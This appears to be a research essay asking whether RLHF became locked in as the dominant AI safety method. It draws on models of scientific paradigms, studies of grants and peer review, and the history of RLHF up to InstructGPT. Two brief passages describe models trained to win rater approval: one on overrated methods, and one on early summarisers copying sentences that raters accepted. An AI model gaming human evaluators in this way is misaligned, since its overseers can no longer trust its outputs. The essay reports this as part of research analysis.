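*Self-Organization, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (Sterman and Wittenberg, 1993) simulates the ideas of the historian Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared set of theories and methods, and replace it only after its failures have accumulated. In the simulation, several paradigms can exist at once, each with its own followers.

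Confidence measures how strongly followers believe in their paradigm, from 0 (sure it is false) through 0.5 (most uncertain) to 1 (sure it is true). Followers spend most of their time on puzzles, and solving them raises their confidence. A puzzle that stays unsolved for long enough becomes an anomaly, which lowers confidence. Confident followers take longer to recognise an anomaly, so past success delays the discovery of a paradigm's failures. Followers also compare their solved puzzles and anomalies with those of rival paradigms.

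Puzzles get harder as scientists extend a paradigm beyond the cases it was made for. The average difficulty of new puzzles is

D = (SP/C)^y

where SP is the number of puzzles solved so far, C is the paradigm's explanatory power, and y sets how fast difficulty grows. Sterman and Wittenberg set y to 1. After 100 solved puzzles, D is 0.5 for a paradigm with a C of 200 and 0.125 for one with a C of 800.

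In Sterman and Wittenberg's model, new paradigms appear by chance, most often when many scientists are working on anomalies. Each starts with five followers and a confidence of 0.5. Scientists tend to leave paradigms that inspire less confidence than the dominant one, and to join those that are large and confident. Size attracts scientists in the model because Sterman and Wittenberg assumed that larger communities get more funding, train more students and have more influence over appointments.

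In one simulation run, two new paradigms appeared four years apart while an older one was in crisis. The second had 13 per cent more explanatory power than the first, and within about ten years it had as many followers. But followers of the first had used their four extra years to solve more puzzles, and were slightly more confident. This attracted a few more scientists, who solved more puzzles. The first paradigm came to dominate, and the second slowly died out despite its greater explanatory power.

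Sterman and Wittenberg pooled 57 runs of 2,000 years each, in which 350 paradigms became dominant and 676 never did. They then estimated how a newcomer's chances depended on its explanatory power, on confidence in the dominant paradigm when the newcomer appeared, and on how many other challengers it faced. For a newcomer of average power, their equation gives these chances of becoming dominant:

| Confidence in the dominant paradigm | No other challenger | One other | Two others |
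|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 94% | 80% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 47% | 17% | Under 1% |

Explanatory power (C) makes much less difference. With confidence at 0.8 and no other challenger, raising C from 200 to 800 lifts the chance from 44 to 54 per cent, and the estimated effect of C is not statistically significant. Explanatory power matters more once a paradigm has won, because stronger paradigms stay dominant longer on average. The published version, *Path Dependence, Competition, and Succession in the Dynamics of Scientific Revolution* (1999), has the same main findings.

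The simulation's design probably explains part of this result. While SP is small, puzzles are easy in every paradigm, so scientists may settle on a winner before differences in explanatory power appear. An approach that was visibly better from the start might do much better than these figures suggest. The simulation also assumes that size is an advantage and does not test this. Finally, the number of scientists is constant, so one paradigm can gain followers only if others lose them, which need not happen in a growing field.

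Quick acceptance can harm a new paradigm. If it appears when confidence in the old one has collapsed, scientists adopt it rapidly, extend it before they have agreed on its basic methods, run into anomalies and lose confidence in it. Paradigms that appear while most scientists still trust the old one are less likely to survive, but those that do grow slowly and get closer to their full potential. A slow start therefore doesn't by itself show that an approach has suffered lasting harm.

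### Methods of unknown merit

Nobody coordinates the adopters in Arthur's model, but lock-in could arise even with a far-sighted funder. Cowan (1991), in *Tortoises and Hares*, modelled a central authority that chooses which technology to use without knowing how good each one is. The authority does better on average than an uncoordinated market, but one technology still comes to dominate, and it may not be the best.

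Lock-in can arise because using a method both reveals how good it is and improves it. Suppose method A is worth 10 per use at the start and method B is worth 12, but unlucky first trials convince a funder that A is better. The funder learns that B started out better only after using A 30 times. If each use adds 0.1 to a method's value, A is now worth 13 and B is still worth 12. Since both improve at the same rate, switching would leave the funder worse off by 1 in every later period, so the funder should stay with A. If each use adds only 0.02, A is worth 10.6 and the funder should switch to B.

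In simulations from Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, stronger learning effects made one technology lock in sooner and made it more likely that this technology was an inferior one. Cowan's historical example is the light-water reactor, which came to dominate nuclear power worldwide despite what Cowan saw as mounting evidence that the design was inferior.

A community can also settle on the wrong option without any learning by use, if people stop testing the right one too early. In Zollman's (2007) model of this, researchers repeatedly choose between two options, such as two drugs. Everyone knows that drug A works half the time, but nobody knows whether drug B works slightly more or slightly less often. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that B is better and uses whichever drug currently looks better to them. They then update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using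 their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

Suppose drug B works 60 per cent of the time, but researchers know only that the rate is either 60 or 40 per cent. A researcher who is 60 per cent sure that B is better gives it to ten patients, and four recover. Each recovery multiplies the odds that B is better by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, so the researcher is now 40 per cent sure and goes back to A. A result this bad or worse happens about 17 per cent of the time, even though B is the better drug. A colleague who started out 80 per cent sure would still be 64 per cent sure after hearing the result, and would carry on with B. But if everyone gives up on B, nobody collects any more evidence about it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

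Zollman found that research communities are more likely to abandon the better approach when everyone sees everyone else's results, because a run of bad luck can then discourage the whole group at once. Communities whose members share results with fewer colleagues reach conclusions more slowly but more reliably. Research on stomach ulcers may have gone wrong in a similar way. In 1954 a study by Palmer convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most of them ignored the possibility that bacteria cause ulcers until Warren and Marshall's work in 1983.

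*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O’Connor and Bruner, 2016) narrowed Zollman's result by showing that fewer contacts help only when the problem is hard. Zollman had set B's success rate at 0.501, almost the same as A's. With six researchers who each make 1,000 trials a round, the advantage of fewer contacts is only about two percentage points when B's rate is 0.51, and it disappears at 0.53. It also shrinks as the community grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rate, a group in full contact gets the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time, after an average of 20 rounds. If each researcher has only two contacts, the group always gets the right answer but needs 1,977 rounds. Rosenstock and colleagues therefore advise against reducing communication, and suggest that researchers sometimes test options they don't currently favour.

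They do accept Zollman's more general conclusion that a community benefits from testing several options for a while. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many known ways of improving group decisions work by prolonging this period. In a review of the field in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reports that diversity helps with hard problems but matters little for easy ones. In several laboratory experiments, limiting what people knew about each other's attempts sometimes improved the group's results. Early research on how to oversee advanced AI was probably a hard problem, because few people worked on it and good evidence was scarce.

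Researchers in these models can at least see whether a patient recovered. In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) ran 2,301 simulations in which success is harder to judge. Each simulated scientist has a theory, represented by a small neural network, and judges it by how well it fits the data collected so far. Scientists whose theories fit poorly are more likely to copy parts of other people's, and a setting controls how strongly they favour the theories that seem to fit best. The scientists generally rated their theories more highly than the theories' predictions of new data justified. Favouring apparently successful theories more strongly increased this overrating. It removed bad theories efficiently but also narrowed the search, so scientists missed better ones.

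Something similar could happen in safety research. Human raters sometimes prefer an answer that contains a serious mistake. If researchers compare methods by how much raters like the results, a method that trains a model to win approval will look better than it is.

Social pressure can add to these problems. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2023) reports that a tendency to conform worsens scientific outcomes overall. Even without such pressure, scientists may be slow to change their minds. In *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026) simulated a community that saw evidence first for phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought burning materials released, and then for oxygen. The community switched theories only after the new evidence outweighed the support phlogiston had built up. This kind of delay is not lock-in, because the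 scientists do eventually switch.

### How an early lead could reinforce itself

An early success leads to lock-in only if something makes the lead grow or keeps others from catching up. *On the Theory of Organizational Path Dependence* (Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch, 2020) lists four such processes in organisations: people benefit from following the same rules, some practices work better together, people get better at what they repeat, and they expect others to make the same choice. All four have plausible counterparts in safety research, and the habits of reviewers and funders could add to them.

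Shared code and datasets of human preferences reduce the work needed to start a new RLHF project. A group that can download a working training program and thousands of recorded comparisons can start with its own idea, while a group working on assistance games may first have to build a model of how people behave. Some alternatives to RLHF also benefit from shared resources. A debate team that trains a model to predict verdicts can reuse much of the same code, though perhaps not the comparisons. The step labels that Lightman and colleagues released should have helped process supervision in the same way that public comparisons help RLHF.

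Skills and training programmes have a longer-lasting effect, because newcomers trained in one approach become mentors themselves within a few years. Mabrok (2026) argues in *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* that a doctorate gives researchers a strong reason to keep using the methods they spent years learning, even if better ones exist. How hard it is to switch depends on the new approach. Someone who knows how to train reward models could probably move to debate research in months, but would need a very different education for agent foundations.

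Common benchmarks make results comparable, which gives researchers a reason to use the benchmarks that others already use. Many benchmarks would favour one approach. For example, a benchmark that scores models by how often people prefer their answers favours RLHF, which trains for nearly the same thing. That benchmark would not measure whether a judge in a debate reaches the right verdict on questions the judge could not answer alone, which is what a debate researcher wants to know, and it could not score a theorem about goal-directed systems. A benchmark of tasks that people find hard to check would shift the advantage towards scalable oversight.

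Reviewers who work on the leading approach may unintentionally favour it. Suppose reviewers accept 30 per cent of papers on their own approach and 20 per cent of equally good papers on others, and each paper goes to one reviewer chosen at random. If half of the reviewers work on RLHF and half on something else, every paper has a 25 per cent chance of acceptance. If four in five work on RLHF, its papers have a 28 per cent chance and the others 22 per cent. The gap grows if conferences recruit their next reviewers from the authors they have accepted. An editor can remove most of the gap by sending each paper to specialists in its subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) cites a literature review that found conservatism among reviewers in science generally, but this does not establish how large the effect is in safety research.

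Funders who follow track records can turn an early result into a lasting advantage, because each grant pays for the preliminary results that support the next application. The size of the advantage depends on how closely funders follow the record. Suppose two approaches are equally good, but the first has three past successes and the second has one. A funder who divides money in proportion to past successes gives the second approach a quarter of it, so work on it can continue and build a record, while a funder who always backs the best record gives it nothing. Mabrok thinks that funding and peer review both work against radical alternatives. He argues this from how the institutions work, and offers case histories rather than measurements. His wider claim, that fundamentally better scientific frameworks exist, also faces Liebowitz and Margolis's objection that nobody knows how good an undeveloped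 option would have become.

Expectations about which methods AI developers will use can be self-fulfilling. Researchers who want to influence real AI systems have a reason to study the methods they expect developers to adopt, and developers find it easier to adopt methods that many people have studied. This may be one of the easiest mechanisms to reverse, because a large developer could quickly change researchers' expectations by announcing plans to use a different method, such as debate. Training specialists in that method would take longer.

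### Forces that work against lock-in

Scientists get credit for being first, which encourages some to avoid crowded approaches. *Network Models in Philosophy of Science*, a 2013 university lecture, summarises two versions of this idea. Philip Kitcher argued that scientists who seek fame may produce better science than those who seek only the truth. Michael Strevens argued that rewarding whoever makes a discovery first encourages a useful variety of methods.

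Sharing credit can give researchers a strong incentive to work on a less crowded approach, even if it is less likely to succeed. Suppose that the leading approach to a problem has a 60 per cent chance of success and a rival has a 20 per cent chance, however many people work on each. If an approach succeeds, everyone who worked on it shares one unit of credit equally. With 100 researchers on the leader, each expects 0.006 units, while the first person to move to the rival expects 0.2. People keep moving until 75 work on the leader and 25 on the rival, when everyone expects 0.008. A quarter of the researchers therefore work on an approach that is a third as likely to succeed.

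This no longer holds if the rival approach needs a minimum number of people. If it has no chance of success with fewer than 20, the first person to switch expects no reward, so nobody goes first, although a group of 25 could sustain itself. If the minimum is 30, even a group of 30 would shrink, because each member expects a reward of about 0.0067 from the rival and could expect about 0.0085 after joining the leader. Rewards for priority therefore protect approaches that one person can pursue, such as much of agent foundations, better than approaches that need large teams and expensive models.

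Easy problems also run out. In Sterman and Wittenberg's simulation, every dominant paradigm that reaches a crisis eventually falls because the remaining puzzles get harder, anomalies accumulate and scientists start looking for something else. For RLHF, the hard puzzles include tasks that human judges cannot evaluate. As these become more common, work on better judging should attract more people even if nobody sets out to support it. Reviewers' interest in novelty has a similar effect, since a tenth small improvement to reward models will usually impress them less than the first successful debate experiment. However, a dominant paradigm can put off this decline for a time by moving to a new application where easy problems remain.

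Funders can sponsor a neglected approach. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, because the person who tries an unpromising method takes the risk while everyone benefits from what they learn. Individuals therefore tend to explore too little, which gives funders a reason to pay for more. They could reserve part of their budget for less popular approaches, or draw lots among proposals that pass a basic quality test. In the credit example with a minimum of 20, a funder who supports the first 20 people can later withdraw, because the group will by then attract others. With a minimum of 30, the funder would have to keep paying. The approach may also have been neglected for good reasons, in which case sponsoring it takes money away from better work.

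One large funder can organise such a programme more easily than many small ones. But if that funder undervalues an approach, researchers working on it may find no other source of funding. Several funders with different views can preserve a variety of approaches without planning to, as long as they do not all rely on the same advisers and track records.

### Five claims to check

If RLHF became locked in at the expense of other approaches, the following claims should be true.

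1. RLHF's early lead owed something to passing circumstances. These might include which models were available at the time, or which ideas a few influential researchers happened to prefer. If RLHF would have taken the lead from almost any starting point, its success did not depend on the path.

2. The returns to working on RLHF rose as more people adopted it. New projects should have become cheaper, or led more reliably to publications and jobs. The gains must also have gone mainly to RLHF, since code and skills that help debate just as much do not put debate at a disadvantage.

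3. Alternatives of similar promise lost money or papers. The comparison is with what they would have received without RLHF's success. Promise here means what well-informed people could have expected at the time, because hindsight makes methods that later worked look more promising than they did.

4. Modest subsidies failed to revive the alternatives. Arthur's model predicts this once the leader is far enough ahead, but it is possible to check only where a funder has tried. Good results that attracted few followers would point to lock-in, while poor results despite adequate funding would suggest that the method was not ready. If the work kept growing after the subsidy ended, RLHF had not locked it out.

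5. RLHF persisted after researchers knew its faults. This is weak evidence by itself, because people reasonably keep a flawed method when they have nothing better. It is stronger if developers kept using RLHF for tasks on which an alternative had already done better, at a cost they could have afforded.

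## Studies of grants, peer review and topic choice in science and machine learning

Economists and sociologists have measured several of the mechanisms that could lock in a research method. Most of them studied medicine, where funders keep records of applications and librarians index papers by subject. They found that early success leads to some later success, and that a prominent scientist can keep outsiders away from a field. However, they tracked people and topics, and seldom tracked competing methods. Studies of machine learning cover a field much closer to AI safety, but they rely more on description and historical argument than on measured effects.

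### Early grants and later careers

Scientists who win grants early in their careers tend to win more later, a kind of pattern that the sociologist Robert Merton called the Matthew effect in 1968. The effect is hard to measure because early winners may simply be better scientists. In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) addressed this problem by comparing applicants with almost the same score.

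The Dutch research council offers recent PhDs grants of €250,000. Reviewers score the applicants, and the council funds everyone above a cutoff. Chance largely decides who lands just above or just below it, so a later difference between these two groups is probably an effect of the grant.

| | Just above the line | Just below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
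| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

Among those who applied for the mid-career grant, about 44 per cent of the earlier winners succeeded and 25 per cent of the earlier losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant instead of 10. On this calculation, giving up explains just under a third of the gap. (With the winners' success rate, it explains about half.)

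Over eight years, the group just above the funding line received about €180,000 more in later grants than the group just below, not counting the first grant. Their publications and citations show no similar jump at the line. Bol and colleagues suggest that later reviewers may have treated the first award as a sign of quality, though the extra time and money may also have helped the winners write better proposals.

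A much larger replication by Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect. It examined 109,624 applications to fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near the funding line, 20 per cent of funded applicants won a later grant, against 18 per cent of unfunded ones. This comparison used only 1,699 applications, and there is a probability of about 9 per cent that the true effect is zero or negative. Most of these funders have no strict cut-off, so chance may play a smaller part in deciding who is funded near the line than it did in the original Dutch study.

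Traag and colleagues then analysed all the applicants together, using citations and review scores to estimate how good each one was. An average applicant who won a grant had a 36 per cent chance of applying again within five years, compared with 29 per cent for one who lost. Winning did not raise the scores that reviewers gave to later applications. If these findings are right, the Matthew effect comes mainly from unsuccessful applicants who stop applying, and reviewers' respect for past awards contributes little.

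British results agree with the Dutch ones on research income and output. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, followed 814 finalists for early-career awards from the Medical Research Council. The 408 winners later had higher research income than the losers, but overall they published no more papers and received no more citations. Among women, however, winners were cited more than losers. The analysis adjusts for age, earlier funding and other recorded differences, but the panel may have chosen winners for unrecorded qualities, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison of applicants just above and below a funding line.

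These studies are good evidence of path dependence in careers, since a nearly random event still affects people's funding years later, but they are not evidence of lock-in, because a small incentive might bring unsuccessful applicants back. Traag and colleagues found a weaker Matthew effect at the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, which they think may be partly because this funder offers bridge grants to highly ranked applicants who narrowly miss funding.

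The Dutch setting resembles AI safety in having few funders, since a single programme is the main source of money for young Dutch scientists. But a safety researcher who is refused a grant may find a job at an AI company, and people can change methods between grants. An approach suffers only if its supporters lose early competitions and then leave or switch to another. Even then the loss may be small. If a refusal lowers the chance of applying again by 7 percentage points, as in the larger study, an approach loses less than one later applicant for every ten refusals. With the Dutch figure of 19 points, it loses about two.

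### How reviewers score novel work and work close to their own

An approach could also lose support because reviewers undervalue unfamiliar ideas or prefer their own kind of work. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested both possibilities in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each 15 of the 150 proposals, which gave 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. The evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

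Evaluators were harder on proposals close to their own expertise. For the same proposal, and after adjusting for each evaluator's general severity, the most distant evaluators gave scores about 0.9 points higher than the closest ones. Boudreau and colleagues assigned the proposals at random, so this difference is strong evidence that distance itself affected the scores. They think specialists score lower because they notice more flaws.

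The result counts against the idea that RLHF researchers favour RLHF papers when they review. If they review like these medical researchers, RLHF papers will face stricter reviewers as the approach grows, which would slow its growth. But Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by subject keywords. Specialists in reward models and in debate would share many keywords but could still disagree about which method deserves support, and the experiment did not test that kind of rivalry.

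Novel proposals received lower scores, though the evidence for this is weaker. Boudreau and colleagues ranked proposals by the share of their keyword pairs that had never appeared together in some 21 million earlier articles. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel one. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised scores.

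Nobody can assign novelty at random, so this estimate depends on the adjustments. Without them, the penalty is 0.25 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The adjusted figure comes from 689 scores for proposals written inside the university, or only about 50 proposals with about 14 evaluators each. Boudreau and colleagues argue that their adjustments capture nearly all the differences between proposals, but they accept that very novel projects may have worse prospects on average.

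Other evidence suggests that people are slow to recognise the value of novel work. The World Economic Forum (2016) summarised a study of papers that combine existing knowledge in unprecedented ways, which make up 11 per cent of all papers. These papers often get few citations for a long time, but the most novel ones have more impact later. If debate is more novel than RLHF, a funder who compares the two by counting citations after two or three years could underrate debate.

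Neither study followed an approach through several rounds of funding, so they show only a possible cause of path dependence. RLHF was also new in 2017 and would have faced the same penalty. Reviewers' caution could favour RLHF over its rivals only once RLHF had become familiar, perhaps because of its early results, while the others still looked strange. The setting is also quite different from AI safety. The medical researchers scored short descriptions of early ideas on their own, and a private funder who can discuss a strange proposal with its author might judge it more favourably.

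### What happens to a field when its leader dies

A successful approach usually has well-known leaders, whose presence may discourage others from trying something different. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied this using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists between 1975 and 2003, all still active shortly before they died. They compared 3,076 small fields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar fields whose eminent scientists had survived.

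After a field's leader died, their former co-authors published about 21 per cent fewer papers in the field than they otherwise would have, while outsiders published about 9 per cent more. Because the co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, the field's total output rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is uncertain. The number of US government health research grants supporting outsiders' papers rose by about 12 per cent. The effects were similar for sudden deaths and for deaths after a long illness, and they were still growing after five years.

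Most of the growth came from people who had worked in other fields. They built on different earlier research, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. This suggests that the field had been missing something while the leader was alive. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the leaders had used their influence over grants and journals to keep outsiders away. They think outsiders were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist. But fewer newcomers arrived where the leader's close collaborators could limit access to money or publication.

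This is evidence of path dependence, because people's choice of topic depended partly on who happened to be leading a field and how long that person lived. It comes closer to lock-in than the grant studies do, since people with good ideas stayed away until the leader died. But nobody tested whether a modest grant would have brought them in sooner. Azoulay and colleagues also note that earlier studies gave little support to the belief that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices. Their own results concern ordinary progress within a settled framework.

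They warn against applying the findings to fields with a different structure. Most biomedical researchers work in small, partly separate communities, and the study covers few fields where a handful of very large teams do most of the work. AI safety, with its large company laboratories, may be more like those fields. Its leaders are also less attached to a single method. Paul Christiano helped to develop RLHF, debate and amplification, so respect for him would hardly discourage anyone from working on debate or amplification. It might have discouraged work on assistance games or agent foundations, but the medical study cannot show whether it did.

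### Has machine-learning research become narrower?

Deep learning, a family of methods that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI research in the 2010s. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) looked for narrowing in the field as a whole. They collected 1.84 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020 and picked out the ones about AI. An algorithm sorted the words in these papers' abstracts into 750 topics, and the researchers kept 557 after removing those that were too general or made no sense. They then measured diversity in three ways.

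Balance depends on how evenly papers are spread over topics. The Herfindahl index measures it by adding up the squares of the topics' shares, so a higher number means more concentration. Weitzman's measure ignores the shares and adds up the distances between topics in a family tree, where two topics are close if they often occur in the same papers. The Rao-Stirling index uses both shares and distances, multiplying the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adding up the results.

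Suppose that a field has three topics. Computer vision and language processing each have 45 per cent of the papers and are close together, at a distance of 0.2. Symbolic reasoning has 10 per cent and is at a distance of 0.9 from both. The Herfindahl index is

0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10² = 0.415

and the Rao-Stirling index is

0.45 × 0.45 × 0.2 + 2 × (0.45 × 0.10 × 0.9) = 0.122.

If symbolic reasoning shrinks to 2 per cent and the other two grow to 49 per cent each, the Herfindahl index rises to 0.481 and the Rao-Stirling index drops to 0.066. Weitzman's measure stays the same, because all three topics still exist and are as far apart as before. None of these measures depends on the field's size, so they can indicate narrowing even while every topic is growing.

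Klinger and colleagues found that the diversity of AI research had stagnated in recent years. Research involving companies tended to be less diverse than university research and more influential, as measured by citations and collaborations. Company researchers concentrated on forms of deep learning that need a lot of data and computing power. They did less work on other AI methods, the social and ethical effects of AI, and uses in areas like health.

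The number of AI papers grew very quickly over the same period. Of those in the collection, 94 per cent appeared after 2012 and 60 per cent after 2018. If diversity was flat while the total more than doubled, many smaller topics probably grew too. They might have grown even faster without deep learning, but data on what researchers published cannot establish that.

Klinger and colleagues found evidence of concentration in research topics, especially in companies. They describe three steps to lock-in: a powerful but flawed design gains momentum, researchers explore fewer alternatives, and people later regret it. They examined only the first two steps. Influential company research might steer universities towards the same topics, but other researchers may also cite it because it is good, and the study does not separate these explanations.

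Of the studies of science described here, this one has the setting most like AI safety, since a few companies employ many of the researchers and own much of the computing power. But it provides little evidence about RLHF, because its data end before RLHF became the usual way to train AI assistants, and its topics, drawn from the whole of AI, are probably too broad to separate debate from reward modelling.

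### The hardware lottery

A method can also fall behind because it does not suit the available machines. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it fits existing hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is deep learning, which researchers neglected for decades.

Most of the necessary ideas existed by the end of the 1980s. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, dates from the 1960s and was reinvented at least twice. In 1989 researchers combined it with convolutional networks, a design suited to images. But most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers, and the ordinary processors of the time were bad at this.

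A layer that connects 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs needs a million multiplications for each example. These don't depend on each other's results, so a machine with 1,000 units working at once could do them in about 1,000 rounds. An ordinary processor carried out its instructions largely one after another, and the data had to pass through a single channel from memory. Training a network with many layers was impractical on such a processor because it repeats this work for every layer and every example.

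Meanwhile, most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as facts and logical rules. These methods suited the programming languages LISP and Prolog, which AI students were expected to learn. Several groups built special machines in the 1980s, but most of the working ones were better suited to logic programs. Hardware for neural networks cost too much to develop without a mass market.

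The solution was the graphics processor, or GPU, a video game chip that carries out many simple calculations at once. Researchers began to train neural networks on GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs. Deeper networks then got better and better at recognising images, and deep learning became the dominant approach.

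This is a plausible case of path dependence, because the timing depended on a market unrelated to AI research, but it is a poor example of permanent lock-in. Symbolic AI had its own languages, machines and trained students, much as RLHF has now, and it still lost its lead once a rival approach worked well. Researchers did lose time, though, and Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded with different hardware.

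Hooker worries that the next change will be harder because chip makers now design processors specifically for the calculations in today's neural networks. A new generation of chips costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so chip makers prefer methods that already have customers. This disadvantages capsule networks, which their inventors designed to correct some weaknesses of convolutional networks. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and other specialised chips. This makes it hard to find out how good they could become, but it does not show that they would have outperformed convolutional networks on better-suited hardware.

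RLHF has little hardware advantage over the other approaches to oversight, because debate, amplification and process supervision can all train the same kinds of network on the same chips, and agent foundations needs hardly any computing power. Debate's wait for capable language models is a closer parallel to neural networks' wait for GPUs.

### Switching costs and shared benchmarks

*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes two waves of unification in machine learning. In the first, around 2015, deep learning pushed other methods to the margins of research on images and language. In the second, the transformer, a neural network first designed for translation, replaced the separate designs that researchers had used in those two areas. Anyone who prefers a different kind of network now has to work with tools built for the standard ones.

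The artificial neurons in spiking neural networks respond only when their inputs change, as biological neurons do, which saves energy. Researchers have proposed these networks since the 1990s, but few people use them. Fishman and Hancox-Li attribute this largely to the difficulty of running them on standard hardware.

They also mention that biological neurons transform each input before adding the inputs together, while artificial neurons add them first. Copying the biological arrangement would in many cases take one line of code, yet few researchers have done it, because they care about performance and have little interest in resembling the brain. The effort of switching cannot explain this case, so an unpopular approach is not necessarily locked out. It helps to ask how much work it would take to try.

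The rise of transformers shows how quickly researchers can abandon a leading design. Convolutional networks once dominated image classification, but by 2022 transformers held the top five places on ImageNet, the field's largest benchmark. Transformers could run on the same GPUs as convolutional networks, so they were easy to try, and the benchmark's shared test data and scoring rule made their advantage clear.

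Other researchers see benchmarks as a source of conformity. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023) argue in *Making Intelligence* that a benchmark and a type of model can reinforce each other. Researchers build models that do well on a popular test, and the models' success makes the test look like a good measure of progress. This would be a form of path dependence, but *Making Intelligence* is a position paper and does not measure how strong the effect is.

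The two accounts can both be true if benchmarks help competing methods that do the same task better and hold back methods with a different aim, such as debate. A mathematics benchmark can help process supervision, because anyone can compare the share of correct answers from a model trained this way with the share from a model trained on final answers alone.

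## How preference-based training took the lead, and what participants say it changed

Researchers were training machines on human judgements well before RLHF became popular. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues cited more than a dozen earlier attempts, some of which already learned a reward from people's comparisons. The main obstacle was the amount of human time required. Some systems learned only while a person was giving them feedback, which is impractical for an Atari game that takes thousands of hours of practice. Others needed less of people's time but handled only small problems, and programmers had to choose in advance which features of the situation mattered.

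The 2017 team reduced the human time each comparison took, mainly by showing people short clips instead of whole performances. It gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as the closest earlier project in less than ten times the human time. Each robot task used 700 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

Paul Christiano had first written about the idea in 2015. In 2023, he recalled that before the 2017 result, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. They therefore took little interest in the harder problems that would remain if it worked, such as what to do when people cannot judge an output. Christiano says he worked on RLHF partly to get others interested in those problems. He also needed it for his own plans, because amplification and similar methods learn from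 expensive feedback too.

An interview from 2018 supports this account, which is useful because people's memories can make a plan look neater than it was. In 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano described amplification as his way of training systems more capable than their overseers. He also said that the latest big machine-learning conference had a few papers explicitly aimed at getting AI to do what people want, up from one at most previously. RLHF therefore had very little alignment research to displace at such conferences.

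### From robots to language models

Christiano wanted to move to language models almost at once. In mid-2017 he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried RLHF on an older type of language model, but the results were not good enough to justify a larger attempt. He had hoped to finish a language-model version by mid-2018 and a first amplification system by the end of the year. He later said both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about two and a half.

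Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, intending to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with debate. In 2018 he set up a larger team to train language models on human preferences. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported the team's first results, using OpenAI's language model GPT-2. The team needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach GPT-2 to continue a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time.

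Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 human judgements, the model copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time with news articles. Yet raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters were only checking whether the text matched the source, a quick test that copied sentences always pass.

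In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fixed much of this by managing the raters better. They sent out comparisons in large batches, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. Raters now agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Raters gave the top score to 45 per cent of the best model's summaries, against 23 per cent of summaries by the people who had written the posts. Christiano, who led the team after Irving left for DeepMind, thought the method was now ready for products. He left OpenAI in early 2021, and Jan Leike took over.

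The product was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the RLHF stage took only 1.6 per cent of the computing that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

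Most of the training requests came from customers trying an earlier version, which had learned only from example answers. For the first version, the contractors had to write requests themselves, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. This is a clear case of increasing returns, since a usable model attracts the requests that developers need to train a better one. But OpenAI could have used the same requests with another training method, so the advantage went more to the company than to RLHF.

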